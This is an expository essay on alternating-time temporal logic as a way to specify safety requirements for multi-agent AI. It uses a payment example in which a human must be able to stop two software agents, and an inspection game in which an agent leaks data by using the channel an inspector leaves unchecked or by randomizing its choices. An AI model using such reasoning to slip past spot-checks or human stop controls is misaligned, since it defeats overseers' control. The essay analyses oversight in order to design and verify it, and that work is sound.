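# Whether strategy logics such as ATL can specify safety requirements for multi-agent AI that temporal logic cannot

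## Temporal logic and ATL, with a small example

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how the state of a system may change over time. Engineers use it to write requirements that a program can check, such as "the machine never enters this state" or "an alarm follows every fault". Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) extends it to describe what the parties inside a system can bring about by their own choices, for example that an operator can halt the machine whatever everyone else does. When several AI agents act alongside people, the system has many such parties. Whether its safety requirements need ATL or can all be written in ordinary temporal logic depends on exactly what each language can express.

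Model checking has the same form for temporal logic and ATL. An algorithm takes a finite model of the system and a formula, and decides whether the formula is true in the model. *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, by Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, traces the method to work by Clarke, Emerson, Sifakis and Queille in the 1980s.

### Runs, LTL and CTL

The simplest kind of model is a transition system. It has a finite set of states, arrows from each state to its possible next states, and, for each state, a list of the basic statements (atomic propositions) that are true there. Every state has at least one outgoing arrow. A run is an infinite sequence of states that follows the arrows, and it represents one complete course that events might take.

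Suppose a company lets software agents handle its purchasing. Each payment is in one of three states, "pending", "paid" or "stopped", and starts as pending. Arrows lead from pending to all three states, including itself, because a payment may stay pending for a round. Paid and stopped are final, so each has only an arrow back to itself. A run from pending therefore either stays there forever or reaches paid or stopped after some number of rounds and remains there.

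Linear-time temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. Pnueli proposed it in 1977, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* entry, and no temporal logic is more widely used in computer science. Its formulas follow this grammar, where p stands for any atomic proposition:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

X φ ("next") is true on a run if φ is true of the same run from its second state onward. φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ holds now or at some later point, and φ holds at every point before that. In practice, specifications mostly use two abbreviations. F φ, short for "true U φ", means that φ holds now or at some later point. G φ, short for ¬F¬φ, means that φ holds now and at every later point. The requirement that an alarm follows every fault is written G(fault → F alarm).

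A transition system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. That silent "all" has a price, because it leaves no way to write that something is merely possible. Computation tree logic (CTL), which Emerson and Clarke introduced in the early 1980s, makes the quantifier explicit: A for "on all runs from here" and E for "on some run from here". In CTL every temporal operator has one of these directly in front of it:

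φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | EX φ | EG φ | E(φ U φ)

The versions with A come from negation, so AG φ is ¬EF¬φ. Laroussinie (2010), surveying temporal logics for games, contrasts two similar CTL formulas. AG(problem → AF alarm) means that an alarm follows every problem, which LTL can also express. AG(problem → EF alarm) means only that some run from every problem state leads to an alarm, which LTL cannot express. CTL* contains both LTL and CTL. It drops CTL's rule about where the quantifiers go, so it allows formulas such as E(G F p), which means that p holds infinitely often on some run.

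In the payment example, EF stopped is true at pending, but AF stopped is false because some runs end in paid. The formula AG(pending → EF stopped) is also true, because some run leads to stopped whenever the payment is pending. This formula would still be true if the payment stopped only when the purchasing software cooperated, even though it looks like a reasonable requirement for a stop button.

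### Closed and open systems

ATL arose roughly from that gap. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) begins from the distinction between closed and open systems. A closed system's behavior depends only on its own state, and a transition system models it well. An open system's behavior depends on its environment's choices as well as its own. For a closed system, we can ask whether every run has a property, or whether some run does. For an open system, we can also ask a question that mixes these two, which is whether the system can make its own choices so that the property holds whatever the environment chooses. This amounts to asking whether the system has a winning strategy in a game against its environment.

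Computer scientists had been asking versions of this question for years. In supervisory control, an engineer looks for a controller that always keeps a machine within its safe states by choosing among its controllable transitions. In program synthesis, the aim is a program whose runs satisfy an LTL formula whatever inputs it receives. This work kept the existing formulas but changed the conditions under which they count as true. Alur and colleagues instead expressed the game in the formula itself and allowed any number of players.

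Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference between CTL and ATL with the cache-coherence protocol for Gigamax, a multiprocessor machine. The protocol, which engineers had already verified, governs how several processors share memory. One requirement was that no processor should ever be permanently locked out of a memory cell. For a processor a, the CTL version was AG(EF read ∧ EF write), which is true as long as all the processors together could let a read and write. The ATL version is AG(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write), which is true only if a can get its access whatever the other processors do. Alur and colleagues call these "collaborative possibility" and "adversarial possibility". The informal requirement was plainly the adversarial one, because a processor that needs the others to cooperate can be locked out permanently if they never do.

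### Game structures and the two payment designs

To evaluate ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ a model has to record who chooses what. A concurrent game structure does this. It consists of

- a finite set of players and a finite set of states;
- for each state, the atomic propositions true there;
- for each player in each state, a nonempty set of available moves;
- a transition function, which gives exactly one next state for each state and each combination of moves, one move per player.

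All players move at once in every round. A player with nothing to decide in a state has only one move there. A run is again an infinite sequence of states in which some combination of the players' moves leads from each state to the next.

The payment example now has three players. A purchasing agent P submits the payment or waits, an auditing agent Q passes or flags it, and a human H allows or stops it. With two moves each, there are eight combinations in the state pending, and the company is considering two designs for what each combination should lead to.

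| P | Q | H | Next state in design 1 | Next state in design 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| submits | passes | allows | paid | paid |
| submits | passes | stops | stopped | paid |
| submits | flags | allows | pending | pending |
| submits | flags | stops | stopped | stopped |
| waits | passes | allows | pending | pending |
| waits | passes | stops | stopped | pending |
| waits | flags | allows | pending | pending |
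| waits | flags | stops | stopped | stopped |

In design 1, the payment is stopped whenever H stops it. Four combinations lead to stopped, one to paid and three back to pending. In design 2, the software ignores H's stop in any round where Q passes the payment. If P submits and Q passes, the payment goes through whatever H does; if H stops and Q flags, it is stopped; otherwise it stays pending. Two combinations therefore lead to paid, two to stopped and four back to pending. The designs differ only in the two rows where Q passes and H stops. A programmer who thought of the human as someone who confirms the auditor's flags could innocently write design 2.

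Both designs have exactly the arrows of the transition system described earlier, and for that reason temporal logic cannot tell them apart.

### Strategies and the meaning of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩

A strategy for a player is a deterministic rule that assigns to every finite history of states one move available to that player in the last state. The rule may use the entire history, so the definition assumes that every player sees every state. A strategy that depends only on the current state is called memoryless.

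A coalition is any set of players, and a joint strategy for a coalition is one strategy for each member. Once the members commit to a joint strategy s, the other players can still do as they please, so a whole set of runs remains possible from a state q. Call this set out(q, s). Then:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at q if and only if coalition A has a joint strategy s such that ψ is true on every run in out(q, s).

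The coalition must have one strategy that works against every sequence of moves by the other players. Alur and colleagues also describe the definition as a game in which, in each round, the coalition picks its moves first and its opponents then pick theirs, knowing what the coalition picked. The coalition must still win, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ concerns the worst case, whether the other players are hostile, careless or broken.

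Bulling and colleagues illustrate this with two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides around a loop with three positions. In each round, each robot pushes or waits. If both do the same thing, the carriage stays put. If only one pushes, the carriage moves one position in that robot's direction. Neither robot can make the carriage reach position 1 on its own, because the other can always keep the carriage still by doing the same thing. Yet if the carriage starts in position 0, the first robot can keep it away from position 1 forever. It waits in position 0, so the carriage either stays there or moves to position 2, and it pushes in position 2, so the carriage either stays there or returns to position 0. The transition system for the carriage includes all these movements but not which robots can cause or prevent them.

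ATL is CTL with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, for any coalition A, in place of the two path quantifiers:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U φ)

As before, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ abbreviates ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(true U φ). ATL* stands to ATL as CTL* stands to CTL. It has state formulas φ, which are true or false at a state, and path formulas γ, which are true or false on a run:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ

γ ::= φ | ¬γ | γ ∧ γ | X γ | γ U γ

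A coalition's goal in ATL* can be any combination of temporal conditions. An example from Alur and colleagues is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F G ¬request ∨ G F grant), which means that player a can ensure that either requests eventually stop or grants keep coming forever. Neither ATL nor CTL* has an equivalent formula.

Replacing A and E by ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ loses nothing, because both quantifiers survive as extreme cases. (The letter A does double duty here, by long custom: alone it means "all runs", and inside the brackets it names a coalition.) Take the empty coalition ∅. It has no members whose moves a strategy could fix, so every run from the state remains possible, and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ is true exactly when ψ is true on all runs. Now take the coalition of all the players. If each of them follows a strategy, there is exactly one run left. Conversely, the players can produce any run they like by agreeing on the moves that lead along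 it. So ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩ψ is true exactly when ψ is true on some run:

Aψ ≡ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ and Eψ ≡ ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩ψ

Every CTL formula therefore has an equivalent in ATL, and every CTL* formula has one in ATL*. The added expressive power comes from coalitions that contain some but not all of the players. A system with only one player has no such coalitions, so ATL reduces to CTL.

A coalition's goal can also include what another coalition can achieve. For a railroad crossing with a train and a gate controller, Alur and colleagues write ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((outside ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G outside). It means that on all runs, whenever the train is outside the gate without permission to enter, the controller can keep it outside forever.

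### Evaluating the two designs

*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) observes that most functionality requirements come down to authorized users being able to achieve their legitimate goals, and that many security properties come down to unauthorized users being unable to compromise the system. The payment example has one requirement of each kind. An *ability requirement* requires that some party be able to bring something about. Here the company wants H to be able to stop the payment, which is written ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped. An *inability requirement* requires that some group be unable to force an outcome. The company wants the two software agents to be unable to push a payment through on their own, so ⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩F paid should be false.

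In design 1, the formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped is true at pending. It is true if H has a strategy that leads to stopped whatever P and Q do. Stopping in the first round is such a strategy, because the table shows that it leads to stopped for all four joint moves of P and Q.

The formula ⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩F paid is false in design 1. P and Q have four possible joint opening moves, and H can respond to each by stopping. This takes the system to stopped, where it stays whatever P and Q do next. Every joint strategy of P and Q therefore allows a run that never reaches paid.

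In design 2 both answers are reversed. If P submits and Q passes in the first round, the payment reaches paid and stays there whether H allows or stops, as the two table rows with that pair of moves show. So ⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩F paid is true, and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped is false because no strategy of H's can rule out this outcome.

| Formula, evaluated at pending | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨P,Q,H⟩⟩F stopped, the same as EF stopped | true | true |
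| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F stopped, the same as AF stopped | false | false |
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped | true | false |
| ⟨⟨Q,H⟩⟩F stopped | true | true |
| ⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩F paid | false | true |
| ⟨⟨P⟩⟩F paid | false | false |
| ⟨⟨Q⟩⟩F paid | false | false |

The row for Q and H shows the fault in design 2, which is that H can stop the payment only with the help of Q, the auditing agent. The last two rows show that P and Q control the money only when they act together, because Q can block P by flagging in every round and P can block Q by never submitting.

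None of these formulas predicts what anyone will do. In design 1, for example, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped is true even if H is asleep and the payment goes through.

In design 1, P and Q cannot force the payment through, and H, the only other player, can prevent it, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G ¬paid is true. But when players move simultaneously, a coalition's inability to force an outcome does not imply that the remaining players can prevent it. Laroussinie gives rock-paper-scissors as a counterexample. Player 1 has no strategy that guarantees a win in the next round, because every choice loses to some choice by player 2. For the same reason, player 2 has no strategy that guarantees avoiding defeat. In games where only one player has a choice at each state, the remaining players can always prevent what a coalition cannot force.

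### How a model checker computes ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F

Looking through strategies one by one is hopeless in general, since a strategy may react to every possible history and there are infinitely many of them. The standard algorithm avoids strategies altogether and works with sets of states. Its basic operation asks what a coalition can force in one step. For a coalition A and a set of states Z,

Pre(A, Z) is the set of states in which the players in A have a joint move that guarantees the next state is in Z, whatever moves the other players make.

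Computing it takes a finite search through the transition table. Goranko (2024), in *Logic-based specification and verification of multi-agent systems*, points out that Pre(A, Z) is precisely the set of states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is true, if Z is the set where φ is true. The rest is repetition. To find the states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is true:

1. Let Z be the set of states where φ is true.
2. Add to Z every state in Pre(A, Z).
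3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

After n repetitions, Z contains the states from which A can force φ within n steps. The process ends because there are finitely many states.

In design 1, for ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped, Z begins as {stopped}. Pending belongs to Pre({H}, Z) because if H plays "stop", every combination of moves leads into Z. Paid does not, because its only arrow leads to itself. Z is now {pending, stopped}, and another repetition adds nothing, so the formula is true at pending. For ⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩F paid, Z begins as {paid}. For each of the four joint moves of P and Q at pending, H has a move that leads to stopped, which is outside Z. The first repetition therefore adds nothing, and the algorithm halts without pending in Z. In design 2, the first computation ends with {stopped} and the second with {pending, paid}.

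The procedure rests on an equivalence:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ

A coalition can force φ eventually exactly when φ already holds or the coalition can force the next state to be one from which it can force φ eventually. Treated as an equation for an unknown set of states, this condition can have solutions that are too large. For example, the set of all three payment states is a solution for ⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩F paid in design 1, although nobody can get from stopped to paid. The model checker finds the smallest solution, which is the correct one, by growing Z from below. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ, it instead starts with all the states where φ is true and repeatedly removes those from which A cannot force the next state to remain in the set, until there are none left to remove.

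We evaluate nested formulas from the inside out. For example, AG(pending → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped) is the earlier stop-button requirement with ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ in place of E. In design 1, the inner formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped is true at pending and stopped, so the implication is true in all three states, and so is the whole formula. In design 2, the inner formula is true only at stopped, so the implication is false at pending and the requirement fails there.

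Bulling and colleagues give algorithms for CTL and ATL that are almost the same. Where the CTL algorithm collects the states that have some arrow into Z, the ATL algorithm collects Pre(A, Z). Alur and colleagues proved that the ATL algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. A transition here is a state together with a combination of moves, so each payment design has ten transitions (eight at pending and one at each final state), compared with five arrows in the plain transition system.

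The algorithm also yields a strategy. Whenever it adds a state to Z, it has found a joint move that works there, and the coalition can play that move whenever it reaches the state. Memoryless strategies are therefore enough for ATL, but not for ATL*. To achieve ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F p ∧ F q), a player may have to pass through the same state twice, going toward p the first time and toward q the second, so it must remember whether p has already happened. A single growing set of states cannot record this, so Alur and colleagues check ATL* with automata that read whole trees of runs, which takes far more computation.

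## What counts as a safety property, and four ways of saying "never"

The company in the payment example requires that the human can stop a payment and that the two software agents cannot push one through. It would probably call both of these safety requirements. But "safety property" is also a technical term in computer science, and neither requirement is a safety property in that sense. Whether ATL can state safety requirements that temporal logic cannot depends on which meaning we use.

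### Safety as a set of runs

Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) distinguishes two kinds of requirement on programs whose processes run concurrently. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In one of the paper's examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. An example of a liveness property is that a program terminates if its input is correct. To prove a safety property, one finds a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. This proof holds even if the computer runs one process forever and never runs the other, a possibility that a liveness proof has to rule out.

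Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. For them a property is a set P of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property if all its runs are in P. Write σₙ for the first n states of a sequence σ. Then P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P implies that, for some n, σₙβ ∉ P for every infinite sequence β.

Every violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, says that you can point to the place in the run where the violation occurs. This makes safety properties suitable for a runtime monitor, a program that checks a run as it unfolds.

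In the payment example, G ¬paid is a safety property because a run violates it as soon as it reaches a paid state. F stopped is instead a liveness property, which Alpern and Schneider define as one that every finite sequence of states can be extended to satisfy. However long a payment has been pending, a stop may still come, so only a whole infinite run can violate the formula. "Stopped within five rounds" is a safety property, because five rounds are enough to see that it has failed.

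Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, ¬paid U approved requires that approval eventually comes and that no payment precedes it. It combines a safety property (no payment before approval) with a liveness property (approval eventually comes), and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits this way. Given a property P, let S be the set of sequences whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. S is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain all of P and every sequence outside S. The sequences in both S and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because if a finite sequence has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L, and if it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

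So safety and liveness together cover everything that one can require of runs. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped is not a requirement on runs. If it were, there would be a set P of runs such that a system satisfies the formula exactly when all its runs are in P. The two payment designs have the same runs, so both would satisfy the formula or neither would. But the formula is true in design 1 and false in design 2.

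Some CTL formulas fall outside this definition too. EF stopped is true at pending, so a set P for this formula must contain every run of the payment system, including the one that stays pending forever. A system with only that run would then count as satisfying EF stopped, even though it never stops. Manolios and Trefler (2003) accordingly place Alpern and Schneider's definition in the linear-time framework, where properties and programs are both sets of infinite sequences.

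Within a single fixed model, however, G ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped does pick out a set of runs: those that never leave the states where H can force a stop. But an engineer could get the same set by giving those states a label of their own and requiring that the label always hold. ATL contributes the calculation of which states get the label.

ATL therefore adds no safety properties under the technical definition. In the everyday sense, a safety requirement is any requirement meant to prevent harm, including "the operator can always stop the machine". Whether ATL can specify requirements of this kind that temporal logic cannot is still an open question. We can start with the most common safety requirement, that something bad never happens.

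### The chain

Take a coalition C, let D be all the remaining players, and let "bad" be true in the states to avoid. There are at least four things that "never bad" could mean:

- AG ¬bad: bad never holds on any run.
- ⟨⟨D⟩⟩G ¬bad: the players in D can keep bad from ever holding, whatever C does.
- ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F bad: the players in C have no joint strategy that is certain to bring bad about.
- EG ¬bad: there is some run on which bad never holds.

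In every state of every concurrent game structure, each of these implies the next.

*AG ¬bad implies ⟨⟨D⟩⟩G ¬bad.* If no run from the state ever reaches bad, any strategy for D avoids bad, because every run it allows is one of those runs.

*⟨⟨D⟩⟩G ¬bad implies ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F bad.* Suppose D had a joint strategy that always avoids bad and C had one that always reaches it. If both sides play these strategies, every player's moves are fixed, so exactly one run results. That run would have to both avoid bad and reach it, which is impossible.

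*¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F bad implies EG ¬bad.* If EG ¬bad were false, every run from the state would reach bad. C would then reach bad whatever strategy it followed, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F bad would be true.

CTL can express only the two ends of this chain. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ is equivalent to A and ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩ to E, so the middle formulas each reduce to one of the ends if C contains every player or none. If some players are in C and others are not, all four formulas can differ.

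Design 1 of the payment example separates the first pair. Let C be the purchasing agent P and the auditing agent Q, let D be the human H, and let bad be paid. AG ¬paid is false because some runs end in paid, but ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G ¬paid is true, as we have seen. The company would not want AG ¬paid, since a purchasing system that satisfied it would never buy anything. Often an outcome is harmful only when the overseer objects to it, so the requirement has to leave the outcome possible and give someone control over it.

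The last two formulas have different truth values in Design 2. P and Q can force the payment through, so ¬⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩F paid is false. EG ¬paid is still true, because the payment stays pending forever if, for example, P never submits and H never stops it. EG ¬paid is therefore a very weak safety requirement, since it can be true just because the agents might happen to refrain.

### The inspection game

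Neither payment design separates the two middle formulas, which are both true in design 1 and both false in design 2. To separate them, we need a game like rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose an agent can leak data through channel 1 or channel 2, and an inspector has time to check only one of them. Both choose a channel in the same round. If the inspector checks the channel that the agent uses, the leak fails and the system enters the state "caught". Otherwise the leak succeeds and the system enters the state "harm". The system never leaves either state.

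| | Inspector checks channel 1 | Inspector checks channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses channel 1 | caught | harm |
| Agent uses channel 2 | harm | caught |

The agent cannot force harm, because the inspector might check whichever channel it uses, so ¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F harm is true. The inspector cannot guarantee that harm is prevented either, because the agent could use the channel left unchecked, so ⟨⟨inspector⟩⟩G ¬harm is false. The agent's inability to force harm therefore does not mean that the inspector can prevent it.

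The difference lies in the order of two quantifiers. The true formula means that for every channel there is a check that catches the agent. The false one would need a single check that catches the agent on every channel. ATL's worst-case assumption, that opponents know the coalition's move before choosing theirs, favors the inspector in ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ and the agent in ⟨⟨inspector⟩⟩. If the players really did move in turn, the same table would give different answers:

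| Order of moves | ¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F harm | ⟨⟨inspector⟩⟩G ¬harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent first, inspector sees the channel | true | true |
| Both at once | true | false |
| Inspector first, agent sees the check | false | false |

AG ¬harm is false and EG ¬harm is true in all three rows, so the truth of the formulas at the two ends of the chain does not depend on who sees what before acting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) defines concurrent choice as choosing without knowing what the others have chosen, so players can choose "at once" even if they act at different times. In *Concurrent Reachability Games*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007) recommend games of this kind as a model of distributed systems, where moves stay hidden until their combined effect appears. A person who reads each proposed action before approving it is in the first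 row of the table. Someone who spot-checks a few of many parallel activities is in the second, and an auditor whose schedule has leaked is in the third. In a second-row system, the easiest fix may be to make the agent declare its channel before the inspector chooses.

### The dual operator

Claims about what a coalition cannot do are common enough that Alur and colleagues gave them their own operator, here written ⟦A⟧:

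⟦A⟧ψ means ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬ψ.

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that A can enforce ψ, and ⟦A⟧ψ means that A cannot avoid ψ. In this notation, ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F bad becomes ⟦C⟧G ¬bad, and the middle step of the chain is that ⟨⟨D⟩⟩G ¬bad implies ⟦C⟧G ¬bad.

A formula with ⟦C⟧ can be true when the same formula with ⟨⟨D⟩⟩ is false. In the inspection game, the agent cannot violate ¬harm on its own, but the inspector, the only other player, cannot maintain it. The introduction to Alur and colleagues' paper nevertheless explains ⟦a⟧G φ as meaning that all the players other than a can together enforce G φ, on the reasoning that if a cannot violate φ on its own, the others can cooperate to maintain it. Someone who relied on that explanation could check ⟦agent⟧G ¬harm, find it true, and wrongly conclude that the inspector can control the leak.

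The formal part of the paper gets this right. It defines ⟦A⟧ by negation, as above, and claims only that ⟨⟨D⟩⟩ implies ⟦C⟧. It then shows that the converse can fail, using a one-round, two-player game with the same structure as the inspection game.

The introduction's reading is correct in turn-based games, where only one player has a choice in each state. Alur and colleagues' railroad crossing is such a game. One of its requirements is that whenever the train is outside the gate, the controller cannot force it in. Alur and colleagues paraphrase this as the train being able to decide to stay out, which is fair because the train and the controller never move in the same round.

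In *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, Pauly (2001) treats the two directions as separate properties of a game. Regularity means that if a coalition can force the outcome into some set, the remaining players cannot force it out of that set. Maximality is the converse, meaning that if a coalition cannot force the outcome into the set, the remaining players can force it out. Pauly also gives conditions that exactly characterize the distributions of power that one round of simultaneous moves can produce. These conditions guarantee regularity but require maximality only for the coalition of all players. The gap in the middle of the chain is therefore a general feature of simultaneous moves.

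### Leaving it to chance

An inspector in this position would naturally toss a coin. That is no help in ATL, which requires success on every run, but it does improve the odds. If the agent uses channel 1 with probability x and the inspector checks channel 1 with probability y, the probability of harm is

x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y.

When y = 1/2, this equals 1/2 for every x, so an inspector who tosses a fair coin keeps the probability of harm at 1/2 whatever the agent does. It also equals 1/2 for every y when x = 1/2, so the agent can guarantee that same probability of harm whatever the inspector does.

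The two guarantees meet in every two-player game of this kind. Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, report a theorem of Donald Martin's which implies that the best probabilities the two sides can secure always add up to 1. No such result holds for winning with certainty when moves are simultaneous, since there are one-step games in which neither side can guarantee a win. So the gap between "the agent cannot force" and "the inspector can prevent" closes when we ask about probabilities instead of certainty, and probabilistic versions of ATL can express those probabilities.

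¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F harm can also offer little assurance, because it can be true even when an agent that chooses its moves by tossing a coin will almost surely cause harm. This happens in the inspection game if a failed leak has no consequences and the agent simply tries again in the next round. De Alfaro and colleagues analyze a game of this form, in which one player throws snowballs at one of two windows and the other must stand behind one of them. No deterministic strategy guarantees a hit, because for each one the other player has a way of standing that always dodges it. But a thrower who tosses a coin to pick the window hits with probability 1/2 in each round, and so eventually hits with probability 1.

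Real inspectors can also make only a limited number of inspections. According to von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), inspection games of this kind have been used to model arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. The paper solves a version where the inspector can spread m inspections over n periods, and the other party, who can count the visits, chooses when to commit a violation. If there can be at most one violation and only its success matters, von Stengel's general formula reduces to a success probability of (n − m)/n. The inspector achieves this by inspecting with probability m/n in each period, where m and n now count the inspections and periods left. One inspection in two periods gives 1/2, as with the two channels, and one in a hundred periods gives 99/100. With a single inspection and no last period, the violator can bring its chance of success as close to 1 as it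 likes by acting with a very small probability in each period. De Alfaro and colleagues prove this for a second snowball game, in which a player must run home past an opponent with one snowball. In all these cases, the violator still cannot force success.

The risk of being caught may deter a violator. Von Stengel also considers games in which a detected violation leaves both sides worse off and the inspector can commit in advance to a randomized schedule. The other party then acts legally as long as any inspections remain. This deterrence depends on what the other party wants. ATL formulas describe only what players can do, so in ATL the inspector is equally unable to prevent harm whether or not the other party fears being caught.

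The theorem that the probabilities add up to 1 treats each side as a single player. In *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) consider teams whose members cannot share secret coin tosses. In their example, two robots have to move an object past a sliding door, and in each round an opponent leaves either the left or the right side open. The robots succeed if both push toward the open side, try again if both push toward the closed side, and break the object if they push in different directions. With a shared secret coin, they would always push together and eventually succeed with probability 1. If each tosses its own fair coin, a round ends in success with probability 1/4, in breakage with probability 1/2 and in another try with probability 1/4, so they eventually succeed with probability 1/3. Brice and colleagues show that independent robots cannot guarantee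 a higher probability of success.

But for any strategy the opponent commits to, even a randomized one, the two robots have a deterministic plan that beats it with probability 1. For such a team, the gap in the middle of the chain therefore reappears even in probabilities. The robots can guarantee success with probability only 1/3, yet the opponent cannot guarantee any positive probability of stopping them.

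## Why temporal logic cannot tell some systems apart

CTL has formulas for the two ends of the chain but no obvious ones for the middle. CTL* is more expressive than CTL, but the two payment designs show that no CTL* formula, however long, is equivalent to ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped.

### Erasing the moves

To evaluate a CTL* formula in a concurrent game structure, we ignore the players. We keep the states and their labels, and draw an arrow from one state to another if some combination of moves leads there. *Reasoning about Temporary Coalitions and LTL-definable Ordered Objectives* (Guelev, 2020) interprets CTL* on game structures in this way.

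For both payment designs, what remains is the same three states with the same labels and the same five arrows. Every CTL* formula then has the same truth value in both, as we can check by working up from the smallest formulas:

- The truth of an atomic proposition at a state depends only on the state's label.
- The truth of ¬φ or φ ∧ ψ depends only on the truth of its parts.
- The truth of X φ or φ U ψ on a run depends only on the truth of its parts along that run.
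- The truth of Eψ at a state depends only on whether ψ is true on some run from there, and the arrows determine which runs there are.

None of these steps uses anything that differs between the designs, so every CTL* formula has the same value in both. But ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped is true at pending in design 1 and false in design 2, so no CTL* formula is equivalent to it. The same goes for ⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩F paid. An infinite list of CTL* formulas would not help either, since no formula on the list can distinguish the designs.

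The argument applies to CTL* and any other language, however expressive, whose formulas we evaluate on the plain transition system.

Alur and colleagues give another such pair. A process controls a variable x, which it may switch from false to true once, and its environment controls a variable y. In the first version, the environment sets y each round without knowing the new value of x. In the second, it can make the new value of y depend on the new value of x. Both versions have the same runs, because any values the environment can produce by reacting to x can also occur by chance. But the environment has a strategy to keep x and y equal forever only in the second version.

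Logicians distinguish two ways in which one language can be weaker than another, both defined in *On Module Checking and Strategies* (Jamroga and Murano, 2014). A language has less *distinguishing power* if the other language has a formula that separates two particular models and it does not. It has less *expressive power* if some formula of the other language has no single equivalent in it that works in all models. CTL and CTL* have the same distinguishing power, although CTL* has more expressive power. The payment designs show that CTL* has less distinguishing power than ATL, which is the more serious of the two weaknesses.

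### Recording the moves

One could reply that no formula can recover who did what because the transition system leaves it out, and that an engineer who cares about the human's stop button should include that information in the model.

We can do this by splitting each state according to the moves that led to it, so that "paid, after P submitted, Q passed and H stopped" is a different state from "paid, after P submitted, Q passed and H allowed". Each design then has eleven states instead of three: the starting state, one state for each of the eight combinations of moves at pending, and two more for staying in paid or stopped. The label H:stop is true in the states that the system enters when H plays "stop", and H:allow is true in those it enters when H plays "allow". H has only one move in the final states, and we call that move "allow" too.

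Now even LTL can tell the designs apart. The formula G(H:stop → stopped) is true on all runs of design 1, but in design 2 it is false on a run where P submits, Q passes and H plays "stop", because that run goes to paid.

This LTL formula is a perfectly good requirement, but it is more specific than ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped. It names one move and requires it to work at once, every time. A system could satisfy ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped because some other move works, or because a sequence of moves does. To express ability itself, we need to quantify over moves, and CTL can do this for a single round. Let a stand for a joint move of coalition A, and also for the label of the states that the system enters when A plays it. Then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ becomes

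⋁ₐ (EX a ∧ AX(a → φ)),

where the large ∨ joins one such condition for each joint move of A. The formula means that for some move of A, there is a successor with that move, and all successors with that move satisfy φ. The part EX a is necessary because AX(a → φ) is trivially true if the move a is unavailable.

For H and the goal "stopped", this gives

(EX H:stop ∧ AX(H:stop → stopped)) ∨ (EX H:allow ∧ AX(H:allow → stopped)).

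In the pending state, the first half is true in design 1. Both halves are false in design 2, because the system may still end up in the paid state whether H stops or allows.

### From one step to many

To express ability within k steps, we apply the same formula repeatedly. Let Φ₀ be φ, and let

Φₖ₊₁ = φ ∨ ⋁ₐ (EX a ∧ AX(a → Φₖ)).

Φₖ is then true exactly where A can force φ within k steps. Each repetition of step 2 in the algorithm for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F corresponds to one more Φ.

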